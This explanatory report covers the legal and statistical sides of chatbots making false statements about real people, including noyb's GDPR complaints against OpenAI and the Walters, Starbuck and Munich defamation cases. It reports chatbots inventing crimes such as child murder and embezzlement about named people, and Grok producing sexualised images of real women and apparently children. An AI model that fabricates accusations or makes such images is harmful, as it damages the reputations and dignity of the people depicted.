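Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as questions people ask a chatbot about journalists. Suppose monthly reports of false accusations rise from 30 to 180. If the number of questions has doubled and press coverage has tripled the share of victims who report, these two changes explain the whole increase, and the chatbot is no more likely than before to make a false accusation per question.

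The framework begins with a precise question that sets out who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst estimates total harm and exposure in two periods and compares how fast they grew. Leaving aside cases where one of them stays flat, there are four results:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
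| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the data are too poor to show a direction, the result is "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, so the trend counts as "mitigating" even though the total harm grew. After rough allowances for error, the probability was 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

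A news database would have given very different results. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, but the estimated number of harms in them rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two entries that each covered many conversations.

The estimate of 4 million is also weak, because nobody counted the harmful conversations. The researchers multiplied their estimate of exposure by the share of poor responses that OpenAI had published for its own models, and assumed that other companies' chatbots performed equally well. The apparent improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's figures. The framework also assumes that biases stay stable between the two periods, which is false if a case goes viral in the second.

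### Corrections and what they assume

The consumer group could ask a random sample of journalists to audit themselves instead of waiting for reports. Suppose it picks 500 journalists from the union's list, 300 agree to take part, and six of them find a false accusation. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

This assumes that the 200 who declined resemble the 300 who took part. The rate among all 500 could be anywhere from 1.2%, if none of the 200 would have found a false accusation, to 41%, if all of them would have. The LMP2 results suggest that people may decline because they fear what they would find. The group can reduce this problem by offering to run the questions for people who decline, without asking for any private facts. A sample of 300 would also probably miss rare faults. A fault that affects one person in 10,000 would have about a 3% chance of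 appearing in it.

Drug researchers make a similar comparison. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of reactions people reported unprompted with the number found by actively monitoring patients, both per 10,000 daily doses. The gap between the two rates measures under-reporting, as long as both groups used the drug in similar ways.

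Checking a random subset of reports corrects for the opposite error, counting reports that are false. If the group has 600 reports, checks 60 at random and finds 45 true, it can estimate that about 450 of the 600 are true, with a 95% interval from roughly 370 to 510. The choice has to be random because the most detailed or alarming reports may be more or less reliable than the rest. To compare crime writers with other journalists, the group should sample each separately. The estimate doesn't cover people who never reported.

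Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals, and *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) describes how matching identities across several sources can produce an estimate of war casualties. Suppose the consumer group has a list of 40 falsely accused journalists, the union's legal helpline has a list of 30, and 12 people are on both. The group's list contains 12 of the helpline's 30, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all victims, the total is:

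N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. The lists contain 58 different people, so about 42 victims are on neither.

*Counting the Uncounted* cites a review by Hook and Regal that identifies the two assumptions most likely to fail. One is that the lists are independent. If the helpline refers callers to the consumer group, the overlap might be 20 instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to 60. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a bad pair because both draw on news reports.

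The other assumption is that everyone is equally likely to appear on a list. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) found that deadlier incidents were more likely to be on record. Such incidents tend to appear on several lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Matching errors usually make the lists look less complete than they are. If the group recognised only eight of the 12 shared names, the estimate would rise to 150.

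Unaware subjects violate the second assumption. Suppose another 300 journalists don't know that the chatbot has accused them. They can't appear on either list, so the overlap and the estimate of 100 stay the same. Adding a third list of complaints would not help. Finding these journalists would require testing the chatbot on people who have not complained or searching the company's logs.

### Stating bounds instead of a rate

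If the group can't defend any of these assumptions, it can still state a range. Suppose it has verified the reports about 20 of the country's 1,000 crime writers. Then at least 2% of crime writers are victims. The reports alone set no useful upper limit, because the other 980 may also be victims without knowing it. If the group assumes that at least a tenth of victims report, there are at most 200 victims, and the range is 2% to 20%.

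Dai and colleagues derive a lower bound for cases in which some of the reports may be false:

IR ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)

IR is the share of the group that has suffered the harm, and β is the group's minimum overrepresentation among the reports. T and F are the reporting rates of the group's harmed and unharmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate for the whole population. T has to be larger than F.

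In their example, β is 1.5, F is 1 and T is 2, so at least half of the group has been harmed. This lower bound depends heavily on T. When a harm is rare, hardly anyone reports, so victims may easily report at 50 times the average rate. With T at 50, the bound falls from 50% to about 1%. An analyst should publish the range of bounds that plausible values of T and F produce.

Some claims don't need these corrections. One verified report proves that the fault exists, no matter how many other victims stay silent or how many false complaints arrive with it. The group can therefore announce that the chatbot has falsely accused at least 20 crime writers. But although crime writers make up a fifth of the reports, the group can't claim that they make up a fifth of the victims, because many of the other victims may never have seen what the chatbot wrote about them.

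## What data-protection law requires when a person reports an output

Ines Tarrow can demand an answer from the chatbot company without the consumer group's statistics. She lives in the EU, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, even if it is already public. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must uphold these rights. Here the controller is the chatbot company, and Tarrow has these rights whether or not she has an account.

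### The rights and the deadlines

| Right or duty | Article | What it means for Tarrow |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5(1)(d) | The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, even before she complains |
| Access | 15 | She can get a copy of her data, with its purposes, its recipients and any available information about its source |
| Correction | 16 | She can have the false conviction corrected |
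| Erasure | 17 | She can have data deleted if, for example, the company has processed it unlawfully |
| Restriction | 18 | While the company checks her claim, it must suspend most uses of the disputed data |
| Objection | 21 | If the company relies on its "legitimate interests", it must stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds |
| Complaint | 77 | She can take the matter to a regulator |

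Article 12 sets the deadlines. If Tarrow's letter arrives on 1 March, the company has to answer by 1 April. It can take two more months if the request is complex, but it has to tell her so by 1 April and explain why. If it refuses the request, it has to give its reasons by 1 April and tell her that she can go to a regulator or a court. It normally can't charge her. It may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who she is.

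A regulator has to inform her about progress within three months. The GDPR sets no date by which it must decide.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. That exception might prevent a politician from having a true statement about a criminal conviction erased, but it is hard to see how it could protect a false statement.

### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

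noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has tested these rights against OpenAI twice. The first case was about a birthday. ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom the complaint did not name. Fortune (2024) reported that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to give him access to his data. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. In response to the access request, OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it had processed, where the data came from or who had received it.

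noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on 29 April 2024. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows how slowly things moved after that. In May the regulator tried to get the two sides to settle, and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment. In June OpenAI sent Schrems another reply, which noyb considered incomplete. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It was still pending in December 2025.

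The second, much more serious case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, which also applies the GDPR. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. In a statement released by noyb and quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he worried that "some think that there is no smoke without fire".

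noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that parts of the answer were true. ChatGPT had his home town right, as well as the number and sex of his children, and the age gap it gave was close to the real one. These details make it hard to argue that the answer was about some other Holmen.

Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a standard reply. noyb then complained to the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025, with a single legal claim: that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). It asked the regulator to do three things:

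- order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen
- restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and have OpenAI notify everyone who received the output
- consider a fine, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover

By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer repeated the story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributed the change to the search feature. The improvement does not prove that the underlying fault was fixed, because Tarrow's chatbot also left out the accusation against her with search on but still repeated it with search off.

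noyb tried to keep the case in Norway. It argued that OpenAI's American company made the decisions about the model, and that the Dublin office mostly handled sales. This did not work, and by the end of June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead. On 24 November 2026, noyb's page for the case still listed it as pending, 20 months after filing.

### Few rulings in Europe, one in Canada

The GDPR generally sends cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base. This spares companies from parallel investigations in every member state, but it puts complaints about OpenAI from all over Europe in one regulator's queue.

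Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, before OpenAI had an Irish base, partly because it gave inaccurate answers about people. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for other breaches, such as training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period.

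The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches, so neither side in a dispute about accuracy can rely on the judgment. The temporary block had more lasting effects, since within weeks OpenAI had introduced age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training.

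Canada's privacy regulators have addressed the questions that noyb's complaints raise. Canadian law gives people rights to access and correct their data, but no explicit general right to have it deleted. In May 2026 the federal regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). They found that OpenAI had not given people adequate means to access, correct or delete their data. All except Quebec's regulator also found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rules. Quebec's law requires accuracy only when a company uses the information to make a decision about the person.

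The federal regulator considers these complaints "conditionally resolved" because OpenAI has introduced new measures and promised more. The federal regulator can only make recommendations, whereas the provincial regulators can issue orders. Even so, Canadians now have a detailed public account of what OpenAI can and can't do about a false answer, which is more than the EU complaints have produced.

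### Whether a model contains personal data

Training data from the web contains personal data. The dispute is over whether the finished model, a file of billions of numbers, does too. If the model contains personal data about Tarrow, she can demand changes to it. Otherwise, her rights cover only the training data and the chatbot's answers.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection regulator argued that language models contain no personal data. It gave the example "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") and argued that a model holds only fragments of this sentence, such as "Mü" and "ller", which it can later assemble. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) sets out the regulator's arguments and rejects them.

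Binns and Edwards reply that GPT-4 handles "Müller" as a single token, but their main objection is that a model represents the same token differently depending on the words around it. It represents "Müller" one way in a sentence about lying and another way in a football report, and the football representation changes again if the previous sentence mentions Thomas or Gerd, the first names of two famous players. The context is often enough to identify one person.

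The Hamburg regulator also argued that training turns text into abstract mathematics and so loses the reference to individuals. Binns and Edwards object that, by that reasoning, encrypting a document would stop it from being personal data, which it does not. The regulator's remaining argument was that links between fragments are patterns in language, not information about anyone. But such a pattern can also be information about a person, as when the phrase "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often comes before "Obama".

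They concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence. A model might add "has lied" to "Mia Müller" only because its training data contained other people named Mia or Müller who had lied, in which case the sentence may not refer to anybody. This concession hardly applies to Tarrow, who has fifteen years of articles online and whose newspaper appeared in the answer.

Denmark's regulator agrees with Hamburg and compares a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from people's data but not the data itself. The comparison doesn't fit, because GPT-4o gave the correct date of birth for most of the famous people in the LMP2 tests, which no statistical report could do. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their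 training data word for word. They argue that if somebody can extract personal data from a model, the model itself is personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Nolte and colleagues report that, under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and regulators have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if nobody can extract personal data from its training by reasonable means and its outputs don't relate to the people whose data trained it. Nolte and colleagues call this "a very high bar". The Board rejected Hamburg's general rule, but it didn't declare every model to be personal data.

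Whether data counts as personal may also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable way to identify the people it describes. The European Commission wanted to write a similar test into the GDPR as part of a reform called the Digital Omnibus. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text in May 2026 removed the test.

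The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their position on 21 October 2026. They would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. noyb's *AI* (2026) criticizes their position for "creating massive loopholes for AI". The test the Council rejected would probably have made little difference to Tarrow, because a chatbot that answers questions about people by name can easily identify them.

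The two views of the model have different consequences:

| | The model contains no personal data | The model contains personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The company has to stop the false answer, for example with a filter | It may also have to change what the model has learned about Tarrow |
| Erasure | It has to remove her data from the training sets and the answers | It may also have to remove her data from the model, or retrain it |
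| Copies | Storing or sharing the model does not process her data | Everyone who stores or shares the model processes her data |

The choice matters most if the company publishes its model for others to download. A filter works only on the company's own service, so anyone with a copy of the model could run it without the filter and produce the accusation again.

When an output is false, there may be no stored fact to correct. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, explains that a hallucination is new information, not a copy of an error in the training data. He says that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A short story in which Holmen robs a bank might not count, but the answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" probably would, because it reads like a biography.

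A probe such as WikiMem could help Tarrow show that the model itself links her name to a crime.

### The defence that users were warned

OpenAI warns in its terms that its output may not accurately reflect real people. The company has a reasonable point, because Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing and requires every reasonable step rather than perfection. The Canadian regulators similarly accept that a wedding speech needs less accuracy than an assessment of someone's job application. noyb probably goes too far when it treats the warning as an admission that the model can't comply with the law.

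The Canadian regulators found OpenAI's warning inadequate. It appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, not next to the answer. It also gave no error rate for answers about people, which OpenAI had never measured for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In one of the regulators' tests, ChatGPT wrongly named an academic as a member of a research project and stuck to the claim when asked to confirm it.

OpenAI has since published figures for other models, whose accuracy on questions about people ranged from 15.5% to 70% without web search. GPT-5-Thinking did far better, with a hallucination rate for biographies of notable people of 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it. The warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is equally true of all these models, so readers can't use it to judge how much to trust any of them.

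Better models could make a warning less useful. Binns and Edwards argue that as a model improves, people are more likely to believe and repeat its answers. They consider disclaimers inadequate, although a European task force on ChatGPT showed early signs of favouring them.

The warning is also addressed to Tarrow's neighbour, and it helps Tarrow only if the neighbour checks the answer. A noyb lawyer quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre objects that a company can't spread false information and then "add a small disclaimer". That objection is strongest after a report. Once Tarrow has sent her certificate, the company knows exactly which statement is false, and correcting it is a reasonable step.

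### The defence that one fact can't be corrected

OpenAI told Schrems that it could not correct a single date. Such a correction is difficult because training spreads what a model learns across billions of numbers, so there is no entry for Schrems that an engineer could edit. The Canadian regulators accept that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that a false claim will never come back.

Article 16 contains no exception for technology that makes correction difficult. If it did, the company with the least controllable system would have the fewest duties. But a regulator can't order something that nobody knows how to do, so technical feasibility still matters.

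Nolte and colleagues show that engineers can change a single fact in a model, but only partly. They edited GPT-J 6B, a small open model, to give a different name for the president of the United States. The model gave the new name when asked directly, and its answer to an unrelated question stayed the same. But it still gave the old name when asked a related question.

OpenAI can stop a false answer without editing the model. It told the Canadian regulators that it may try fine-tuning, and that it can prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. It can also now block one detail about a public figure and leave the rest, which it had told Schrems it could not do. The defence is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024. Deleting a fact from an existing model may still be infeasible, as OpenAI maintains, but the company can now suppress a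 single false statement, at least for some people.

The new measures leave gaps. OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, which may be impossible for someone with a common name. It described blocking single details as a solution for public figures, whom it generally recognises by whether they have a Wikipedia page. For a private person, it may instead block the whole name, as it did in 2023 for the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff after ChatGPT had been telling people he was dead. Hanff argued that a filter was not erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, apparently without success.

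Tarrow would not want a block on her whole name either. Readers and sources look her up, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss her might make them suspicious.

### Access requests as an audit method

Pooled data can reveal much more about how a system treats people than one person's data can. Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation that pools drivers' data, helped Uber and Ola drivers request records of their work. The drivers were dissatisfied with what they received and went to court in Amsterdam. The companies argued that using access requests for a collective campaign abused the right of access, but the district court rejected this in 2021. In 2023 an appeal court ordered the companies to disclose more, including information about automated decisions.

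*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study by Reuben Binns and others, used such records to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. It found that drivers' pay fell and Uber's cut rose after the company introduced dynamic pricing, a change that no driver could have established from their own trips.

The method works well for Uber because the company keeps a separate record for each driver. Training data for a language model isn't organised by person, so a request to a chatbot company returns much less.

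The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes one access request. On 17 June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training and the names of the companies that had supplied or received their data. Unhappy with the response, they complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to the Irish regulator. In October 2024, 16 months after the request and after the Irish regulator had intervened, OpenAI sent a copy of the personal data it held and explained what categories of data it had processed and with whom it had shared them.

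The complainant was still not satisfied, so OpenAI wrote again about the training data. It explained that it had no index for finding everything about one person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had not found the complainant's. It also promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The complainant did not respond to the regulator's last message, and the regulator recorded the case as resolved.

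Finding no match for Tarrow's email address is weak evidence that the training data doesn't mention her, because most articles by or about her would contain her name but not her address. OpenAI warned that its search could not find every mention of a person. It told the Canadian regulators that for someone with a common name, it will disclose only whether the name appears in the training data.

Users can get more information than other subjects can. ChatGPT's export tool gives them their account details and past conversations, though the Canadian regulators found some of the files, with names like "model_comparisons.json", very difficult to read. OpenAI has promised a more readable format. But a subject without an account has nothing to export, and the conversation describing Tarrow as a criminal is in the neighbour's account.

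The consumer group can still use access requests to audit how the company handles complaints. It asks its 20 verified crime writers to send the same letter on the same day, requesting both access and correction. The replies will show how long the company takes, whether similar people get similar answers, and how many requests it rejects because it can't verify the sender's identity. The Canadian regulators could not get the number of such rejections from OpenAI. The replies are unlikely to explain why the chatbot accuses the writers.

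The Digital Omnibus could make coordinated requests harder. Under the Commission's proposal, as Mondaq describes it, a company could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The company would have to demonstrate the abuse, but only to a "reasonable level". EU data-protection authorities want the rule to depend on abusive intention, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Journalists who want to know why a chatbot calls them criminals are clearly trying to protect their data, but drivers who want to check their pay might find that harder to prove.

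## When a complaint creates liability or a duty to act

Data-protection law gives Ines Tarrow a way to get a false claim corrected. Defamation law may let her win compensation or a court order forbidding the company to repeat the claim. Other laws set deadlines for dealing with particular harms, such as fake intimate images. Under most of these laws, her position is stronger once she has told the company exactly what is wrong.

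### What a defamation claim needs

The rules vary between countries and between US states. In *Starbuck v. Google*, the Delaware Superior Court listed five elements, which would apply to Tarrow like this:

| Element | Tarrow's evidence |
|---|---|
| The statement is defamatory, meaning that it would damage a reputation | The chatbot claimed that a court had convicted her of embezzlement |
| It reached a third party ("publication") | The neighbour read it |
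| It refers to the person suing | It gave her name and her newspaper |
| The third party understood its defamatory character | The neighbour knew that embezzlement is a crime |
| It caused injury | She could show lost work or distress, though Delaware doesn't require proof of financial loss for some kinds of accusation |

The statement must also be false, and in the United States the publisher normally has to be at fault.

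The answer Tarrow got herself does not count as publication, because nobody else received it. A court might also disregard the three false answers the consumer group generated on her behalf. The neighbour's answer, which the group left out of its count, matters most here because the neighbour read it without being asked to test anything.

### Negligence, actual malice and notice

A private person in the United States usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" with "clear and convincing" evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. The Supreme Court introduced this rule in 1964 to protect criticism of public officials.

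Both standards are awkward to apply to a chatbot, because nobody at the company read the sentence about Tarrow before the neighbour did. Courts look for the required state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, not in the company as a whole. Before Tarrow complains, those people know their model sometimes makes things up, but they have never heard of her. Once they have her letter and certificate, they know this claim is false, and they can't plead ignorance if the chatbot repeats it to someone else.

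A letter that arrives in March can't prove what the company knew in February, so Tarrow would also need a dated record of another user receiving the claim after the letter arrived. Even that might not be enough to prove actual malice. US courts have treated a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice, but a company that tried a reasonable fix and failed has not refused to retract.

### Walters v. OpenAI

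Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia over a ChatGPT answer that falsely accused him of embezzlement. One person had seen the answer, and Walters never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

That person was the journalist Frederick Riehl. According to ABA Journal, ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link to the lawsuit he wanted summarised, and produced the false account only after further questions. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce made-up answers before, had seen its warnings, and knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Within about 90 minutes he found that the account was false, and he never published it.

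The court gave judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025 for three reasons, each sufficient by itself. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) quotes the main passages:

- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it.
- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to hallucinate, but the judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters was also a public figure, and he did not challenge the OpenAI expert who called the company's precautions industry-leading.
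- **No damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had not requested a retraction.

The first reason depends heavily on Riehl being a very sceptical reader. The First Nation that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert believed what it read, and Tarrow's neighbour had no reason to know about training dates. The second reason depends partly on Walters not calling his own expert. Goldman notes that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard that a court then measures it against.

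The American think tank AEI sees a benefit in the ruling because it rewards companies for disclosing their products' flaws. But if a general warning always defeated a claim, victims would lose even when readers believed every word.

### Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck did complain first. He is suing Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025. They include claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of them is true.

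His complaint describes these events, which no court has yet tested:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck posts on X about false claims by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and asks for a retraction. A Google employee contacts him the same day |
| 22 February 2024 | He posts again and tags a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then follows his account |
| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she has been unable to help him and has resigned |
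| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He sends two written notices, which reach Google's legal department |
| 14 August 2025 | Google's AI produces the first of the 22 outputs |

When Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That response addresses the earlier complaints better than it does the lawsuit, since every output on his list dates from 2025.

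His evidence that other people read the outputs is weaker. He alleges that his children and colleagues received them. He also says two unnamed people approached him, one to ask whether the assault allegations were true and the other apparently convinced that he had joined the attack on the US Capitol. The figure of 2.8 million recipients comes from the chatbot.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case before the two sides had exchanged any evidence. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused. At this stage, a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed, not whether he probably will. She rejected each of Google's three arguments:

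- **Publication.** Starbuck does not yet have to name the people who read the outputs. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that they believed them.
- **Actual malice.** Neither side gave the court the two notices. They may have identified the same 22 claims and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but did nothing. If so, they would be evidence of actual malice.
- **Damages.** Google wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where damages can't be presumed. His account of emotional distress was enough even there.

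Google relied on *Walters*, but the Georgia court had decided that case after seeing the evidence. Judge Adams did not know what warnings Google's users had seen, so she could not decide what effect the warnings had.

The most disputed part of her ruling concerns the chatbot's alleged confession to an engineered bias. Google objected that manipulative prompts had produced the confession. The judge called the theory of an engineered bias "sensational" but would not dismiss it before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

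Google's objection seems right on the substance, since chatbots' accounts of their own workings are unreliable. If such a confession is enough for a lawsuit to proceed, anyone can prompt a chatbot to produce one and force the company into an expensive exchange of evidence. The best defence of the judge is that she was applying an undemanding test. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the case, describes Delaware's rules on what a plaintiff must allege as "unusually permissive". The notices to the legal department are much better evidence, and might have been enough for the case to proceed without the confession.

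The ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed Starbuck. He still has to prove who read the outputs and what the responsible staff knew. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two strangers would eventually have to be named and questioned.

The judge also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that it can. The motion did not rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Hoover discussion argues that this law does not protect AI-generated content.

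### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Two German publishers won a court order against Google without having to prove fault. In January 2026, Google's AI Overview had answered searches by linking the publishers to scams run by unrelated companies. On 2 February their lawyer sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. Google asked for more information two weeks later.

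On 28 May a Munich regional court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), turns on a distinction between two kinds of responsibility. German courts had treated search engines as indirect participants in a harm, who have to act only after someone tells them of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as directly responsible, for three reasons:

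- The overview answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, instead of just listing links.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources.
- The publishers could not have sued the source websites, which had never made those claims, so they might have had no remedy against anyone.

Someone directly responsible can face an injunction even if they were not careless. The court did not have to decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when somebody complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, since Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anybody.

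The court also viewed warnings differently from the court in *Walters*. Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that the overview was a complete statement that gave readers no reason to check it. If people had to verify every link, the feature would be much less useful.

Google also had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and customer reviews were not enough. Google argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition because its search engine had stopped showing the text. The court disagreed, because Google had not made a binding promise with a penalty attached and its algorithms might produce the claims again.

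Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the falsehood was ordinary but the theory of liability was unusual. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that in an earlier case, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the overview in question was not false.

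The ruling would help Tarrow less if she wanted money, because German law normally requires fault for damages. It also concerns companies and a search summary, but individuals have a similar right to protect their reputation, and much of the reasoning would apply to a chatbot. The ruling could still be overturned. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and repeated this in a statement to Xpert.Digital (2026).

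### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

A lawsuit is too slow to help someone when a fake nude picture of them is spreading online. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to make these requests.

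A request needs four things:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone acting for them
- enough information to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image was published without consent
- contact details

The person doesn't have to prove that the image is fake, identify who made it or show that anyone was careless. If they send a valid request at 9 a.m. on Saturday, the platform has until 9 a.m. on Monday to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows about.

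The Grok scandal shows the rule's uses and limits. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs other people had posted. Grok posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in swimwear and does not show how many images were altered photographs of real people. In January, X restricted image generation to paying users, then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

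The women in those pictures could not use the 48-hour rule because it took effect four months later. If the same thing happened now, the rule would cover only some of the images. An "intimate" image must show nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini would probably not qualify, however humiliating it was. The rule applies to images on a platform, not to images someone generates and keeps private. Platforms also have to find only identical copies, so if a user generated a slightly different picture, the woman would have to send another request.

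She also can't sue a platform under the Act for ignoring her, because only the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can enforce the removal rule. She may have claims under other laws. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, used such laws to sue Grok's developer, xAI, in January 2026. She alleges that she reported fake images of herself, that X first replied that they broke none of its rules, and that Grok kept making them after a promise that it would stop. If St. Clair can prove this, her case has the kind of notice that *Walters* lacked.

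Civil-liberties groups object that the Act makes it too easy to remove lawful material. A platform has little time to check a request, and the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The person who posted the image has no procedure for objecting. These are real drawbacks, but a slower process would fail many victims, because an image can reach thousands of people within hours.

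### Notices under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all illegal content, including defamation where national law forbids it. Under Article 16, any service that stores content for its users must give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. If somebody posts the neighbour's screenshot on X, Tarrow can send X a notice with the exact link, an explanation of why the post is illegal, her name and email address, and a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate.

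X then has to confirm that it received the notice, make a decision and tell her how to challenge it. The decision must be "timely", but the DSA sets no specific deadline.

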